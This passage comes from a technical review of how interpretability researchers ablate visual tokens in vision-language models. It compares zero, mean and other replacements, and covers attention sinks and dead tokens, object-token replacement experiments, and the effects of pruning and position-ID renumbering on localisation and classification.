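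Replacing a token with zeros has different effects in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL from the first layer onwards, because Qwen2.5 has biases in its query, key and value maps and Vicuna, the language model in LLaVA-1.5, does not. Qwen3 dropped these biases. In Qwen2.5, a zero vector gets the learned constants $b_Q$, $b_K$ and $b_V$ as its query, key and value. Its logit for a query $q$ at distance $n - m$ is proportional to $q^\top R_{n-m}\, b_K$, which can take any value. In the three-token example, a logit of 3 would give the slot a weight of 0.84, and a logit of −3 would give it 0.01. The slot's value is also no longer zero, and its own attention is no longer spread evenly.

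Zeros also do not stay zero in CLIP's encoder. If researchers zero a patch before CLIP adds the position vectors, the position vector remains. If they zero it afterwards, the encoder's LayerNorm subtracts the mean and then adds a learned bias, so the zero vector becomes that bias.

### Length and direction of an average vector

Neo and colleagues used the mean partly to preserve the norm, or length, of visual tokens. By the triangle inequality, however, an average vector is never longer than the average length of its members:

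$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \Big\rVert \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i \rVert.$$

The two are equal only if all the vectors point the same way. The unit vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ average to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has a length of 0.71. For $n$ unit vectors whose average pairwise cosine is $c$, the squared length of the mean is

$$\frac{1}{n} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)c,$$

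so for large $n$ the length approaches $\sqrt{c}$. This is also the average cosine between the mean and the individual vectors.

A shorter mean makes almost no difference to the first layer's queries, keys and values, because RMSNorm removes the length. It matters for how the token changes afterwards. Li and colleagues assume that each layer adds an update whose length $C$ does not depend on the length of the token $h$. If $\phi$ is the angle between them, the token turns by an angle $\theta$ with

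$$\tan\theta = \frac{C \sin\phi}{\lVert h \rVert + C\cos\phi}.$$

Adding a perpendicular update of length 1 turns a token of length 40 by 1.4 degrees and a token of length 1 by 45 degrees. A zero vector becomes the update itself. Multiplying the mean by a constant can correct its length but does not make its direction typical of real tokens.

The choice of mean also matters. A global mean averages over all positions and images. Neo and colleagues computed theirs from the 28.8 million tokens of the ImageNet validation set, but tested it on photographs from another dataset, COCO. Liu and colleagues also used a global mean from ImageNet.

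A per-position mean is the average of the tokens at one grid location over many images. It keeps what is typical of that location, such as traces of CLIP's position vectors or a tendency for sky to appear at the top. On average, the norms of these means are at least as large as the global mean's, by the same inequality. Per-position means suit LLaVA-1.5's fixed grid, but Qwen2.5-VL's grid changes with the image, so researchers would first have to resize all images to the same dimensions.

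A per-image mean averages all of an image's tokens, so it summarises the scene. In the example, the dog's tokens make up 2.8% of that average, and neighbouring tokens also contain traces of the dog.

Using one vector for the whole region also gives all sixteen tokens identical keys before rotation. If the differences in rotation are small, they all get about the same logit $s$ and together contribute about $16e^s = e^{s + 2.77}$ to the softmax denominator. The block then receives as much attention as a single token with a logit 2.77 higher. Real dog tokens differ, so for a given query one may get a high logit and the rest low ones.

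### Measured lengths and similarities

Li and colleagues measured the average length of visual tokens after the projector in four open models, using 1,000 samples from three benchmarks:

| Model | Visual tokens (mean ± standard deviation) | Text tokens | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 ± 45.58 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.88 ± 25.73 | 0.86 | 66 |
| Kimi-VL | 4.78 ± 2.21 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
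| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 ± 2.03 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found a similar gap on 5,000 COCO images, with vector lengths of roughly 10 to 1,000 for visual tokens and 0.3 to 1 for text. They argue that long visual tokens produce large attention logits, but they leave out the normalisation before attention, which removes the length. Li and colleagues' explanation, that long tokens change direction slowly, fits the architecture better, and they found that visual tokens changed less than text tokens from layer to layer.

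In LLaVA-1.5, the standard deviation of the visual tokens' vector lengths is larger than the mean, which suggests that a few vectors are extremely long. For example, three vectors of length 670 and 573 of length 37 would produce the same mean and standard deviation. The average length therefore describes the distribution poorly, and the longest vectors have the most influence on the mean vector.

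*LatentLens* (2026) measured token lengths in nine combinations of three language models and three vision encoders. Visual tokens were often 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens, and a few had lengths above 100,000. In each combination, the longest token had large values in all its coordinates, and these values followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Correctly scaled Gaussian noise can imitate this pattern. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, each token has 4,096 coordinates, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a length of about 64. A standard deviation of 0.62 gives the average length of 40.

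Random noise scaled to the length of a real visual token still points in a very different direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between independent noise and a real token is typically within about 0.02 of zero. The mean of the visual tokens is too short, but its direction is more plausible. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.38 between projected visual tokens, compared with 0.04 between language tokens. If all visual tokens had the same length, their mean would be 62% as long as each token, and its average cosine with them would also be 0.62. The 62% is only a rough guide for a global mean, because tokens from different images may be less alike and their lengths vary.

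Zero replacement is at the other extreme, with a length of zero. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, multiplied all visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 by 0.01, which would reduce an average length of 40 to 0.4. The early layers then changed the visual tokens much as they change text tokens, and the model understood images less well. Scaling preserved the tokens' directions, so a change in length alone can disrupt processing. A zeroed token has the same problem and also loses its original direction.

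*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) measured how a replacement affects attention in image-only models. These models have four registers, extra tokens that do not represent any patch. It replaced the registers after every block and compared the attention patterns on 1,000 images with the originals. With zeros, the patterns diverged further with each layer, while mean replacement largely preserved them. After a single edit at the input, later blocks can write new information into the edited positions. Replacing the registers after every block prevents this, so the result does not give the size of the effect in LLaVA-1.5.

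### Sink tokens

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention but contributes little to the output. In language models, the first token is usually one. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5, mostly in the background and in the same places regardless of the question. Inside the language model, these tokens have very large values in coordinates 1415 and 2533, as the first token does. Preventing text tokens from attending to the sinks barely affected performance, while blocking attention to an equal number of random visual tokens reduced it significantly.

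The vision encoder also produces sinks, which have very long vectors. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) found that most tokens leave the encoder with a length below 60, but three to five per image exceed 100. The language model gave these long tokens about seven times as much attention as the others. Fan and colleagues, however, report that the language model largely ignores them. *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that they receive high attention in the early layers, which may explain part of the disagreement.

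Ablating a region that contains a sink can free a lot of attention without removing much information. Removing a sink with 60% of a query's attention would make every other weight 2.5 times as large, so most of the freed attention would go to the tokens that already have the most. When Fan and colleagues removed the sinks at the input of LLaVA-1.5, the attention moved to sinks in the system prompt, and the average benchmark score barely changed, at 52.8 compared with 52.7. A large change in an attention map after ablating a region is therefore weak evidence that the region mattered.

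Not all models have sinks at visual positions. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) examined these positions in 25 models for massive activations, which are values thousands of times the typical size. Ten models had them, on between 1.7% and 100% of images, and the other fifteen had them on none. Kang and colleagues' threshold does not distinguish these two groups well, because it selects at least 83% of visual tokens in 21 of the 25 models. An ablation that uses this threshold to exclude sinks may therefore exclude most of the image.

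Replacements differ in whether they can create massive activations. Ngnawé and colleagues found that neither zero vectors nor Gaussian noise at visual positions triggered one. But when they scaled the vectors in a 5-by-5 block of tokens to a tenth of their length in InternVL3.5-8B, the massive activation moved into the block. Gradually fading a region towards zero can therefore cause an effect that replacing it with zeros does not. The tokens that naturally develop massive activations are mostly those that share least with the rest of the image. A mean vector consists largely of what visual tokens share, so it should rarely develop one, although the study did not test this.

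Editing pixels can also move a massive activation to another token, create a new one or remove an existing one. Ngnawé and colleagues observed all three after common image corruptions, and removal was the least frequent.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) describes a visual sink as a token whose key points in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. It found this pattern in all of its ten models that had visual sinks. In the first layer of a model without biases, a zeroed token has a zero key, which has no direction, so the token cannot become a sink in this way. Once the token's vector is no longer zero, it has an ordinary key and this argument no longer applies.

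Sinks also affect the choice of mean. *Tango* (2026) found that some sinks in SigLIP, another vision encoder, appear at the same positions in every image. A separate mean for each position would reproduce these sinks only at those positions, whereas a global mean would add a weak trace of them to every replacement token.

### Dead tokens

Fan and colleagues also found that about 30% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens, which they call dead tokens, are nearly the same in every image. Dead tokens point away from the vectors for words and barely change as they pass through the language model. Removing them raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1.

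Kim and colleagues compared the average vector of each group of tokens across images. The cosine similarity was 0.993 for dead tokens and at least 0.990 for both kinds of sink, but 0.857 for the remaining "alive" tokens, which carry the information specific to an image. Fan and colleagues found that dead tokens receive less than 8% of the text's attention. But Kim and colleagues found that, as a group, dead tokens account for about as much attention as alive tokens when attention between visual tokens is included. Removing many dead tokens at once can therefore change how the remaining visual tokens interact.

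Sink and dead tokens together make up about 40% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens, so a control that replaces 16 random tokens will include about six that carry almost no information about the image. If the dog's tokens are mostly alive, the control removes less information, and the comparison overstates how much more the dog's tokens matter than others. Choosing control tokens only from the alive group would avoid this. In resampled replacement, about six of every 16 randomly chosen vectors will likewise be sink or dead tokens.

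The global mean mixes all these groups in one vector and may not resemble any of them. LLaVA-1.5 receives many near-identical dead tokens with every image, so a block of near-identical vectors is not very unusual. Mean replacement is unusual because it puts exact copies of a vector that lies between the groups where the surrounding tokens suggest an object. The average dead token may be a better constant, because it has a realistic length and direction and the model already receives similar vectors in every image. It would still need testing against zeros and the ordinary mean, because a dead token in the middle of a dog may not have the same effect as one in an empty sky.

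## Experiments that replace object tokens with an average embedding

In October 2024, Neo and colleagues published an experiment that several later studies of visual tokens follow. They replaced the tokens of one object in LLaVA-1.5 with copies of an average vector from ImageNet, then checked whether the model could still identify the object. They chose this average partly to match the norm of real visual tokens and partly to stay within the model's normal range of inputs.

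### Object, neighbouring and random tokens

The test images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. Neo and colleagues chose images with fewer than four labelled objects and only one example of the target object, which had to be small (1,000 to 2,000 square pixels). They kept only images where the model missed the object when noise covered it. These criteria left 4,318 images.

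The researchers had the model describe each image and checked whether the description contained the object's exact name. They also asked it a yes/no question about whether the object was there. For a separate set of 100 hand-picked images, they asked open questions such as "What is on the bed?" and started the model's answer with "It is a".

The researchers chose the tokens to replace in five ways:

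- the object's own tokens
- the object's tokens plus one or two rings of neighbours
- tokens whose vectors were more than two standard deviations longer than average, often called register tokens
- random tokens
- tokens with high scores from integrated gradients, a method that moves the input in steps from a baseline to its actual value and adds up how strongly the score for "Yes" responds to each token on the way

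Integrated gradients requires a baseline, so it also depends on a choice of replacement value. The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers that became wrong. The token counts are averages for descriptions and yes/no questions.

| Replaced tokens | Number | Description | Yes/no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and one ring | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
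| Object and two rings | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| High-gradient | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 250 | 24% | 0% | 17% |
| Register | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Replacing the object tokens and one ring of tokens around them reduced performance more on every task than replacing 40 high-gradient tokens. Neo and colleagues concluded that information about an object is concentrated around its original location in the image. Replacing register tokens, which some researchers had suggested hold a summary of the whole picture, had little effect.

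The three tasks differ in how easily an answer changes. A description counts as wrong if the model writes "puppy" instead of "dog" or mentions something else. This may be why replacing 250 random tokens affected a quarter of the descriptions and none of the yes/no answers.

The LLaVA-1.5 results appear to come from far fewer than 4,318 images. Outside the random-token rows, every percentage for descriptions and yes/no questions is a multiple of 1/39. For example, 15.38% is 6 out of 39 and 51.28% is 20 out of 39. With a sample of 39, the 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 30% for the object's tokens alone and 36% to 66% with one ring of neighbouring tokens added. The neighbour effect is therefore unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. The open-question percentages fit a sample of 90, presumably the images out of 100 that the model answered correctly before any tokens were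 replaced.

Neo and colleagues repeated the experiment with LLaVA-Phi, which uses the smaller language model Phi-3. The effect of neighbouring tokens was even larger in this model. Replacing only the object's tokens changed 28% of the yes/no answers, and also replacing one ring of tokens around them raised this to 86%. The yes/no percentages are consistent with a sample of 488 images.

### Information outside the object's outline

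The replacement happens before the language model's first layer, so the language model cannot have spread information about the object to the neighbouring tokens. Any such information in those tokens must come from the encoder, which mixes information between patches, or from what the neighbouring patches themselves show, such as a dog's shadow or lead.

*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* gives separate evidence of the encoder's role. 

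This 2025 paper tested how well LLaVA identifies parts of objects when a region's patches cannot exchange information with the rest of the image. Blocking this exchange only in the language model had little effect, but blocking it in the encoder as well had a large effect. Most of the information about object parts was therefore already in the tokens when they left the encoder, and much of it depended on attention between the region and its surroundings.

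Masks that miss the object's edge are unlikely to explain the whole neighbour effect. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced every token that the object touched by even one pixel, and also replacing a ring of surrounding tokens did further damage. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of objects the model listed correctly fell from 58.1% to 19.4% with the object's tokens replaced, and to 11.3% with one ring added.

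The effect also appears in video models. *CircuitProbe* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaced object tokens in key frames with an average embedding from 10,000 ImageNet images. In the image-trained version of LLaVA-NeXT, yes/no accuracy fell by 54% when only the object's tokens were replaced, by 66% when one ring of surrounding tokens was also replaced, and by 72% with two rings.

A larger block of average vectors may also cause more spoofing. The random-token controls do not rule this out, because they scatter the average vectors across the picture. Each replaced token keeps most of its neighbours, which may contain much of the same information. A better control, which none of these studies included, would replace a compact block of background tokens with the same size and shape as the object and its ring.

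### Drawing boxes and listing objects

Schaumlöffel and colleagues extended the design in May 2026 to a second task, in which the model gives the coordinates of a box around a named object. They tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and the 8-billion-parameter InternVL-3.5. Their final set contained 2,248 objects in 1,720 COCO images.

They scored boxes by intersection over union, the area that the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The localisation score averages the success rates at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For classification, the model listed the objects in the image, choosing from COCO's categories. Each cell below gives localisation first and classification second, in per cent.

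| Replaced tokens | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 / 58.1 | 47.0 / 65.3 | 72.6 / 83.3 |
| Object | 5.9 / 19.4 | 7.4 / 31.4 | 11.3 / 33.2 |
| Object and one ring | 0.7 / 11.3 | 0.6 / 15.1 | 3.8 / 23.7 |
| High-gradient | 15.8 / 44.0 | 13.1 / 49.2 | 16.2 / 71.0 |
| Random | 35.1 / 56.6 | 45.3 / 63.9 | 70.5 / 83.0 |
| Register | 35.1 / 59.5 | 46.5 / 65.0 | 72.6 / 83.4 |

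The object's tokens made up 8% of the total in LLaVA-1.5. In InternVL-3.5, they made up 13% of the thumbnail tokens and 10% of the tile tokens. The high-gradient and random rows used 8% of the tokens for LLaVA-1.5 and 16% for InternVL-3.5.

Replacing the object's tokens reduced each model's localisation score by 83% to 84% of its original value, even though the three models started at very different levels. Classification scores fell by 52% to 67%. Replacing high-gradient tokens damaged InternVL-3.5's bounding boxes almost as much as replacing the object's tokens did, but barely affected its lists.

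The researchers repeated the test on Pascal VOC, another photograph collection. With InternVL-3.5, replacing object tokens reduced localisation from 85.8% to 26.4%, and replacing the same number of high-gradient tokens reduced it to 27.0%. Classification fell from 97.1% to 52.9% when object tokens were replaced, and to 89.3% when high-gradient tokens were replaced. The evidence that object tokens matter more than other influential tokens is therefore much stronger for naming an object than for drawing its box.

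Shrinking the replaced area by one ring of tokens nearly eliminated the effect, and LLaVA-1.5-7B still scored 31.7% on localisation and 55.3% on classification. For a dog that fills 4 by 4 tokens, shrinking by one ring means replacing only the middle four tokens and leaving twelve intact. Shrinking by two rings leaves nothing to replace in an object that size, so the near-zero effect in that condition is weak evidence about small objects.

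Replacing the object's tokens only in InternVL-3.5's thumbnail lowered localisation by 36.4 points, while replacing them only in the tiles lowered it by 9.7. Classification fell by 9.5 and 6.6 points, respectively. Replacing both sets lowered classification by 50.1 points, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe this as synergy rather than redundancy, but for classification, either the tiles or the thumbnail was nearly enough on its own, as redundancy would predict. A heatmap that scored the two separately would greatly underestimate how much InternVL-3.5 relied on the object.

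### Copying object tokens into the background

In another experiment, Schaumlöffel and colleagues left the object in place and replaced one or two rings of background around it with randomly chosen copies of the object's own tokens. The 4-by-4 dog would grow to 6 by 6 or 8 by 8 tokens, with pieces of ear and paw scattered around the edge.

With one ring of copies, the boxes that the models drew best matched the correct box enlarged by one token on each side. With two rings, they best matched the correct box enlarged by two tokens on each side. The researchers repeated the copying with ten random seeds and found this pattern in all three models.

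They conclude that the models treat a group of object-like tokens as a container whose extent matters more than the arrangement of tokens inside it. Shuffling the tokens within the object hardly changed localisation in LLaVA-1.5, which supports this conclusion. The support is weaker for InternVL-3.5, where localisation fell by about half.

The experiment also shows that a realistic replacement can mislead a model. Copied dog tokens are normal visual tokens with normal lengths, but they made the dog appear larger. If researchers used them to ablate a patch of grass, the change in the model's box would partly reflect the added dog rather than the missing grass.

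### How much damage the average does by itself

Neo et al., Schaumlöffel et al. and Liu et al. all replaced object tokens with an average embedding from ImageNet, and none compared it with zeros, noise or any other value at the same tokens. Their agreement therefore does not show that the results would hold with a different replacement.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues' random controls provide some evidence that scattered average vectors are fairly harmless. When they replaced 48% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens at random, classification fell only from 58.1% to 54.8%, although localisation fell from 35.3% to 25.7%. This would have replaced about half of the object's tokens. The model could evidently name objects from the remaining tokens, despite more than 270 copies of the average vector in its input.

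Zhang and colleagues got less reassuring results. In the image-trained LLaVA-OneVision, accuracy on open questions fell by about 15% whether they replaced 13 register tokens or 900 random ones. In the image-trained, 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, it fell by about 45% with 13 register tokens replaced and 40% with 900 random ones. Because the loss didn't grow with the number of tokens replaced, it is unlikely to measure the information in them. Even a few average vectors may have disturbed these models, or the ablated runs may have differed from the original runs in some other way.

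Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing object tokens with the language model's vector for the object's name. If the video showed someone picking up a towel, they replaced every towel token with the vector for the word "towel". In one comparison on open questions, accuracy was 17.3% with the average vector and 82.9% with the correct word's vector. Using the wrong word's vector lowered performance.

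They take this as evidence that the model reasons with language-like concepts. But putting "towel" into the input also reveals the answer to a question about which object the person picked up, much as adding the word to the prompt would. The comparison shows that the model uses what researchers put in the object's slots, but it doesn't test whether the average vector is neutral, since the word was not meant as a neutral replacement.

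### Spatial relations after the object is gone

Liu and colleagues applied the design to spatial relations in August 2026. They used 614 photographs from the What's Up benchmark, each showing a target object and a reference object, such as a mug to the left of a plate. The benchmark's researchers used a tripod and changed little between photographs except the placement of the objects (*What's "up" with vision-language models?*, 2023).

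For each photograph, the model drew a box around each object and chose the correct relation from four options. The researchers replaced the tokens of either the target or the reference. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in per cent:

| Replaced tokens | Share of tokens | Target box | Reference box | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84.5 | 86.6 | 96.1 |
| Target | 4.2 | 19.6 | 86.3 | 94.8 |
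| Target and one ring | 6.7 | 2.6 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| Reference | 6.5 | 84.3 | 25.6 | 95.8 |
| Reference and one ring | 10.2 | 83.3 | 4.3 | 92.8 |
| Random | 4.2 | 84.4 | 86.5 | 95.4 |
| Random | 6.7 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 94.5 |

Replacing the target's tokens lowered its localisation score by 65 points and relation accuracy by 1.3 points. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered relation accuracy by 0.7 points, a difference of about four photographs. Also replacing one ring of tokens around the target lowered relation accuracy to 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for the matching random control.

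Liu and colleagues conclude that spatial reasoning needs a coarse layout of the objects but not their precise locations. This conclusion rests mainly on the Qwen2.5-VL results. LLaVA-1.5-7B also kept its relation accuracy, but it started at 24.8% on a four-way question, where guessing gives 25%, so its stability shows nothing about how the model handles relations. LLaVA-1.5-13B started at 40.2%, which left limited room for a drop.

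*Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) examined 102 left/right pairs of What's Up photographs and found the reference object at the centre of the image each time. The target's side of the image gave the correct answer in 101 of the pairs. A model can therefore answer almost all of these questions by locating the target, without comparing its position to the reference object's, which may be why replacing the reference had so little effect.

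The localisation score is much stricter. Suppose the correct box covers 4 by 4 tokens and the model draws a box of the same size shifted two columns sideways. The boxes share 8 tokens and cover 24 in total, so their intersection over union is 0.33 and the prediction fails at every threshold. The model may still have placed the object on the correct side of the picture.

### Does the replacement mark the object's place?

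Mean replacement removes the contents of the target's tokens but leaves a block of identical vectors in their place. If the target was a mug on the left, the left side of the grid now contains a mug-shaped group of copies. The copies share a key, so a query that matches one matches them all, and their position IDs still give their rows and columns. The language model could use this information to place the missing mug on the left.

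If so, relations survive because the replacement reveals the answer. This also weakens Li and Janson's argument for trusting a small effect. The average vector does not depend on the image, but it is placed where the object's mask is, and in these photographs the mask's position nearly determines the correct answer.

Existing results do not settle whether the silhouette explanation is correct. Liu and colleagues found that blocking attention to the object's tokens in every layer lowered relation accuracy much more than blocking attention to random tokens. This fits the silhouette explanation, because blocking leaves nothing at those positions for the question tokens to attend to, but accuracy could also have dropped because the blocking itself disrupted the model.

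The silhouette follows the object's edge to within about one token, so a model that simply drew a box around it should often pass the lowest threshold. Qwen2.5-VL scored only 19.6%, which suggests that it usually did not do this. It might still have used the silhouette for a rough position, and researchers could look for signs of this in the wrong boxes. If most of them fall on the target's side of the picture, the model still has a rough position from some source.

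That source could also be the neighbouring tokens, which contain traces of the object from the encoder. The drop to 89.7% when one ring of neighbours is also replaced suggests that they contribute. Replacing wider rings would help separate the two explanations, since the traces should weaken with distance while a larger silhouette would still show the side. If the figure levelled off near 90%, that would favour the silhouette.

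A more direct test would be to replace the target's tokens with background tokens, which leave no uniform block. The tripod photographs are convenient for this because the picture with the mug on the right shows bare table where the mug sits in the left-hand picture. However, the encoder may have mixed traces of the right-hand mug into those table tokens, which would favour the wrong answer. Background tokens from elsewhere in the same picture as the target avoid that problem but fit the location less well.

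Removing the target's tokens while keeping the other tokens' original position IDs would leave no vectors to attend to at the target's location. If relation accuracy stayed near 95% both with removal and with background tokens as replacements, the block of average vectors could not be what preserves it. If accuracy fell sharply in both cases, that would support the silhouette explanation, since the traces of the target in neighbouring tokens would still be there.

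For left/right questions, researchers could still use the average vector if they replaced both the target's tokens and the mirror-image block on the other side of the picture. The two silhouettes would then no longer reveal which side the target was on. Replacing a random 6.7% of tokens lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by only 1.6 points, so a much larger drop would be hard to attribute to the lost background.

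## Experiments that remove tokens or hide them from attention

Removing an object's tokens, unlike replacing them with average vectors, leaves no silhouette. Most of the evidence about removal comes from token pruning, which speeds up vision-language models by discarding the visual tokens that seem least useful. Although researchers prune tokens hoping to keep the model's answers the same, rather than looking for changes as they do in ablation, both methods run the model on a shortened sequence. Pruning experiments therefore show how much harm the shortening can do by itself.

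### Renumbering after pruning

In *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning*, Chien, Lin and colleagues tested five models on RefCOCO, a benchmark in which the model reads a phrase describing one object in a photograph and draws a box around that object. They kept the half of each image's visual tokens that received the most attention from the encoder's class token, a vector that summarises the whole image. They then compared giving the remaining tokens consecutive position IDs, as pruning software usually does, with keeping their original IDs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

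| Model | All tokens | Half, renumbered | Half, original IDs | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.14 | 15.34 | 51.42 | 88% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 87.58 | 56.35 | 75.50 | 61% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 85.96 | 49.16 | 73.48 | 66% |
| MiniGPTv2 | 88.69 | 2.73 | 68.91 | 77% |
| Shikra | 87.65 | 9.40 | 49.33 | 51% |

Because both conditions discard the same tokens, only the numbering can explain the difference. In LLaVA-1.5, the numbering accounts for 36 of the 41 points lost, and the removal of 288 visual tokens accounts for the other 5 or so. Shikra recovered much less, partly because of which tokens it kept. When the researchers kept evenly spaced tokens instead, original IDs brought its accuracy back to 80.13%.

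Keeping the original position IDs cannot make up for the missing content of removed tokens. With PruMerge+, which leaves about a quarter of the tokens, LLaVA-1.5 scored 3.56% with consecutive IDs and 28.70% with the original ones.

Numbering made little difference to questions that did not ask for a location. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.93% with all tokens, 61.44% when half were kept with their original IDs, and 60.43% when half were kept and renumbered. On two other question-answering benchmarks, the three scores were within about a point of each other. *Nüwa* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast for existing pruning methods, which largely preserve question answering but do much worse at locating objects.

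### Scrambled order and closed gaps

Consecutive numbering can give tokens the wrong IDs in two ways. Pruning code often ranks tokens by score and passes them on in ranked order. Suppose five tokens have scores of 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3. Sorting by score puts the fourth token first, then the first, fifth, second and third. The software numbers them in that order, so their positions are scrambled even though no token is missing. The code may also keep the original order but close the gaps left by removed tokens, which gives every token after a gap an ID that is too low.

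Chien and colleagues tested these errors by giving LLaVA all its visual tokens with either scrambled or shifted IDs. Each error alone significantly lowered accuracy on RefCOCO but had minimal effect on GQA, so wrong IDs can lower accuracy even when no visual content is lost.

Discarding 1% of MiniGPTv2's visual tokens reduced accuracy on RefCOCO from 87.35% to 18.58%, but on GQA only from 59.6% to 58.77%. MiniGPTv2 uses 256 visual tokens per image, so 1% is two or three tokens. But if the remaining tokens enter the language model in order of score, nearly all of them receive position IDs that belong elsewhere in the image. Ablation code that drops three tokens and keeps the rest in row order would shift no token by more than three positions, and the 1% result doesn't show how much harm that would do.

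Renumbering the remaining tokens to close gaps in their position IDs can still greatly lower scores when many tokens are missing. With half the tokens left after evenly spaced pruning, which should preserve their order, LLaVA-1.5 scored 7.83% on RefCOCO with renumbered IDs and 47.08% with the original IDs. With random pruning, which can scramble the order, it scored 9.25% with renumbered IDs and 44.99% with the original IDs.

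If LLaVA-1.5 keeps every second visual token and numbers the remaining ones consecutively, each row of the image shrinks from 24 tokens to 12, so two rows take up the position IDs that one row used to. The dog in rows 10 to 13 keeps eight of its 16 tokens. Counted from the first visual token, their new IDs match those of two smaller dogs side by side in rows 5 and 6 of an intact image, one in columns 5 and 6 and the other in columns 17 and 18.

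Removing only the dog's 16 tokens distorts the grid far less, since vertical neighbours beside the dog go from 24 positions apart to 20. None of these pruning experiments measured the harm from such a small change. Researchers can avoid the question by keeping the original position IDs, which adds almost no time. In a speed test, LLaVA-1.5 took 52.46 milliseconds to produce its first token with the original IDs and 52.22 without them, and used the same amount of memory.

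Original IDs have a drawback after heavy pruning, because the gaps make the remaining visual tokens more distant from one another and from the text. *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* compares the two numberings in LLaVA-1.5-7B with 77.8% of the tokens removed. Accuracy on one of RefCOCO's test sets was 30.4% with original IDs and 3.9% with consecutive ones. On MME, a general test of perception, consecutive IDs scored higher, at 1,370 versus 1,325. They also did better at reading text in images, especially when few tokens remained. Ablating one small object leaves about 97% of the tokens in place, so the drawback of original IDs should be much smaller there.

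Like *VPRune*, *S²Prune* (2026) keeps the original position IDs, but it does so for models with separate time, height and width IDs. It discards tokens only after the language model's first layer, which would be too late for an ablation because every later token could already attend to the object's tokens in that layer.

### Why drawing a box depends on position IDs

The encoder's position vectors could give visual tokens information about their places in the picture. Chien and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a patch's position from its vector at different depths in LLaVA's encoder. It was right 98.37% of the time at layer 1, 61.92% at layer 12 and 2.61% at layer 23, whose output goes to the projector. Guessing among 576 positions would be right 0.17% of the time, so the layer 23 vectors still contain a little position information.

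Schaumlöffel and colleagues found the same decline with separate classifiers for rows and columns. After the projector, strong position signals survived mainly at the image's four corners. Inside the language model, positions became easier to predict again, with a peak around layer 12 or 13 in the LLaVA models and layer 7 in InternVL-3.5. The team suggests that the language model uses the corner signals to work out where each row ends and so rebuilds the grid from a one-dimensional sequence, in which case an error in the sequence would also make the grid wrong.

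The layers where position IDs matter most fit this account. *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* started with consecutive IDs in every layer of a pruned LLaVA-1.5 and restored the original IDs in one layer at a time. Restoring them in the seventh layer alone raised accuracy on RefCOCO more than fivefold. Gains remained large up to about layer 21 but almost disappeared when the restored layer came after that.

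### Shuffling the visual tokens

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also shuffled visual tokens just before they entered the language model, which left each token's contents unchanged but put the tokens in the wrong positions. They shuffled either all the image's tokens or only those within the object's outline. Each figure is a percentage averaged over three random shuffles.

| Task and shuffled tokens | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL-3.5 |
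|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation, none | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Localisation, object only | 35.3 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| Localisation, whole image | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Classification, none | 58.1 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| Classification, object only | 58.4 | 65.2 | 83.2 |
| Classification, whole image | 62.4 | 67.0 | 81.2 |

Shuffling the whole image almost eliminated correct boxes in all three models but barely affected their ability to list objects. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved at listing objects, from 58.1% to 62.4%. This gain is larger than the variation between shuffles would explain, but the experiment does not show what caused it.

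The near-zero localisation scores also show that the language model can make little use of the faint position traces in the visual tokens. Each token keeps whatever trace the encoder left in it after a shuffle, so if the model could use those traces well, it could have recovered the original layout of the image.

The harm from renumbering therefore depends on the question. Someone who removes a dog's tokens and asks the model to list the objects in the picture can expect similar results with the original or new position IDs. If the task is to draw a box around the remaining cat, a worse box may be due to the new numbering rather than the dog's removal. Questions such as "Is the mug to the left of the plate?" fall somewhere between, and neither the shuffling nor the pruning results establish how much renumbering would affect the answers. Researchers could check by keeping every token and changing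 only the IDs, as Chien and colleagues did.

### Dropping tokens at random

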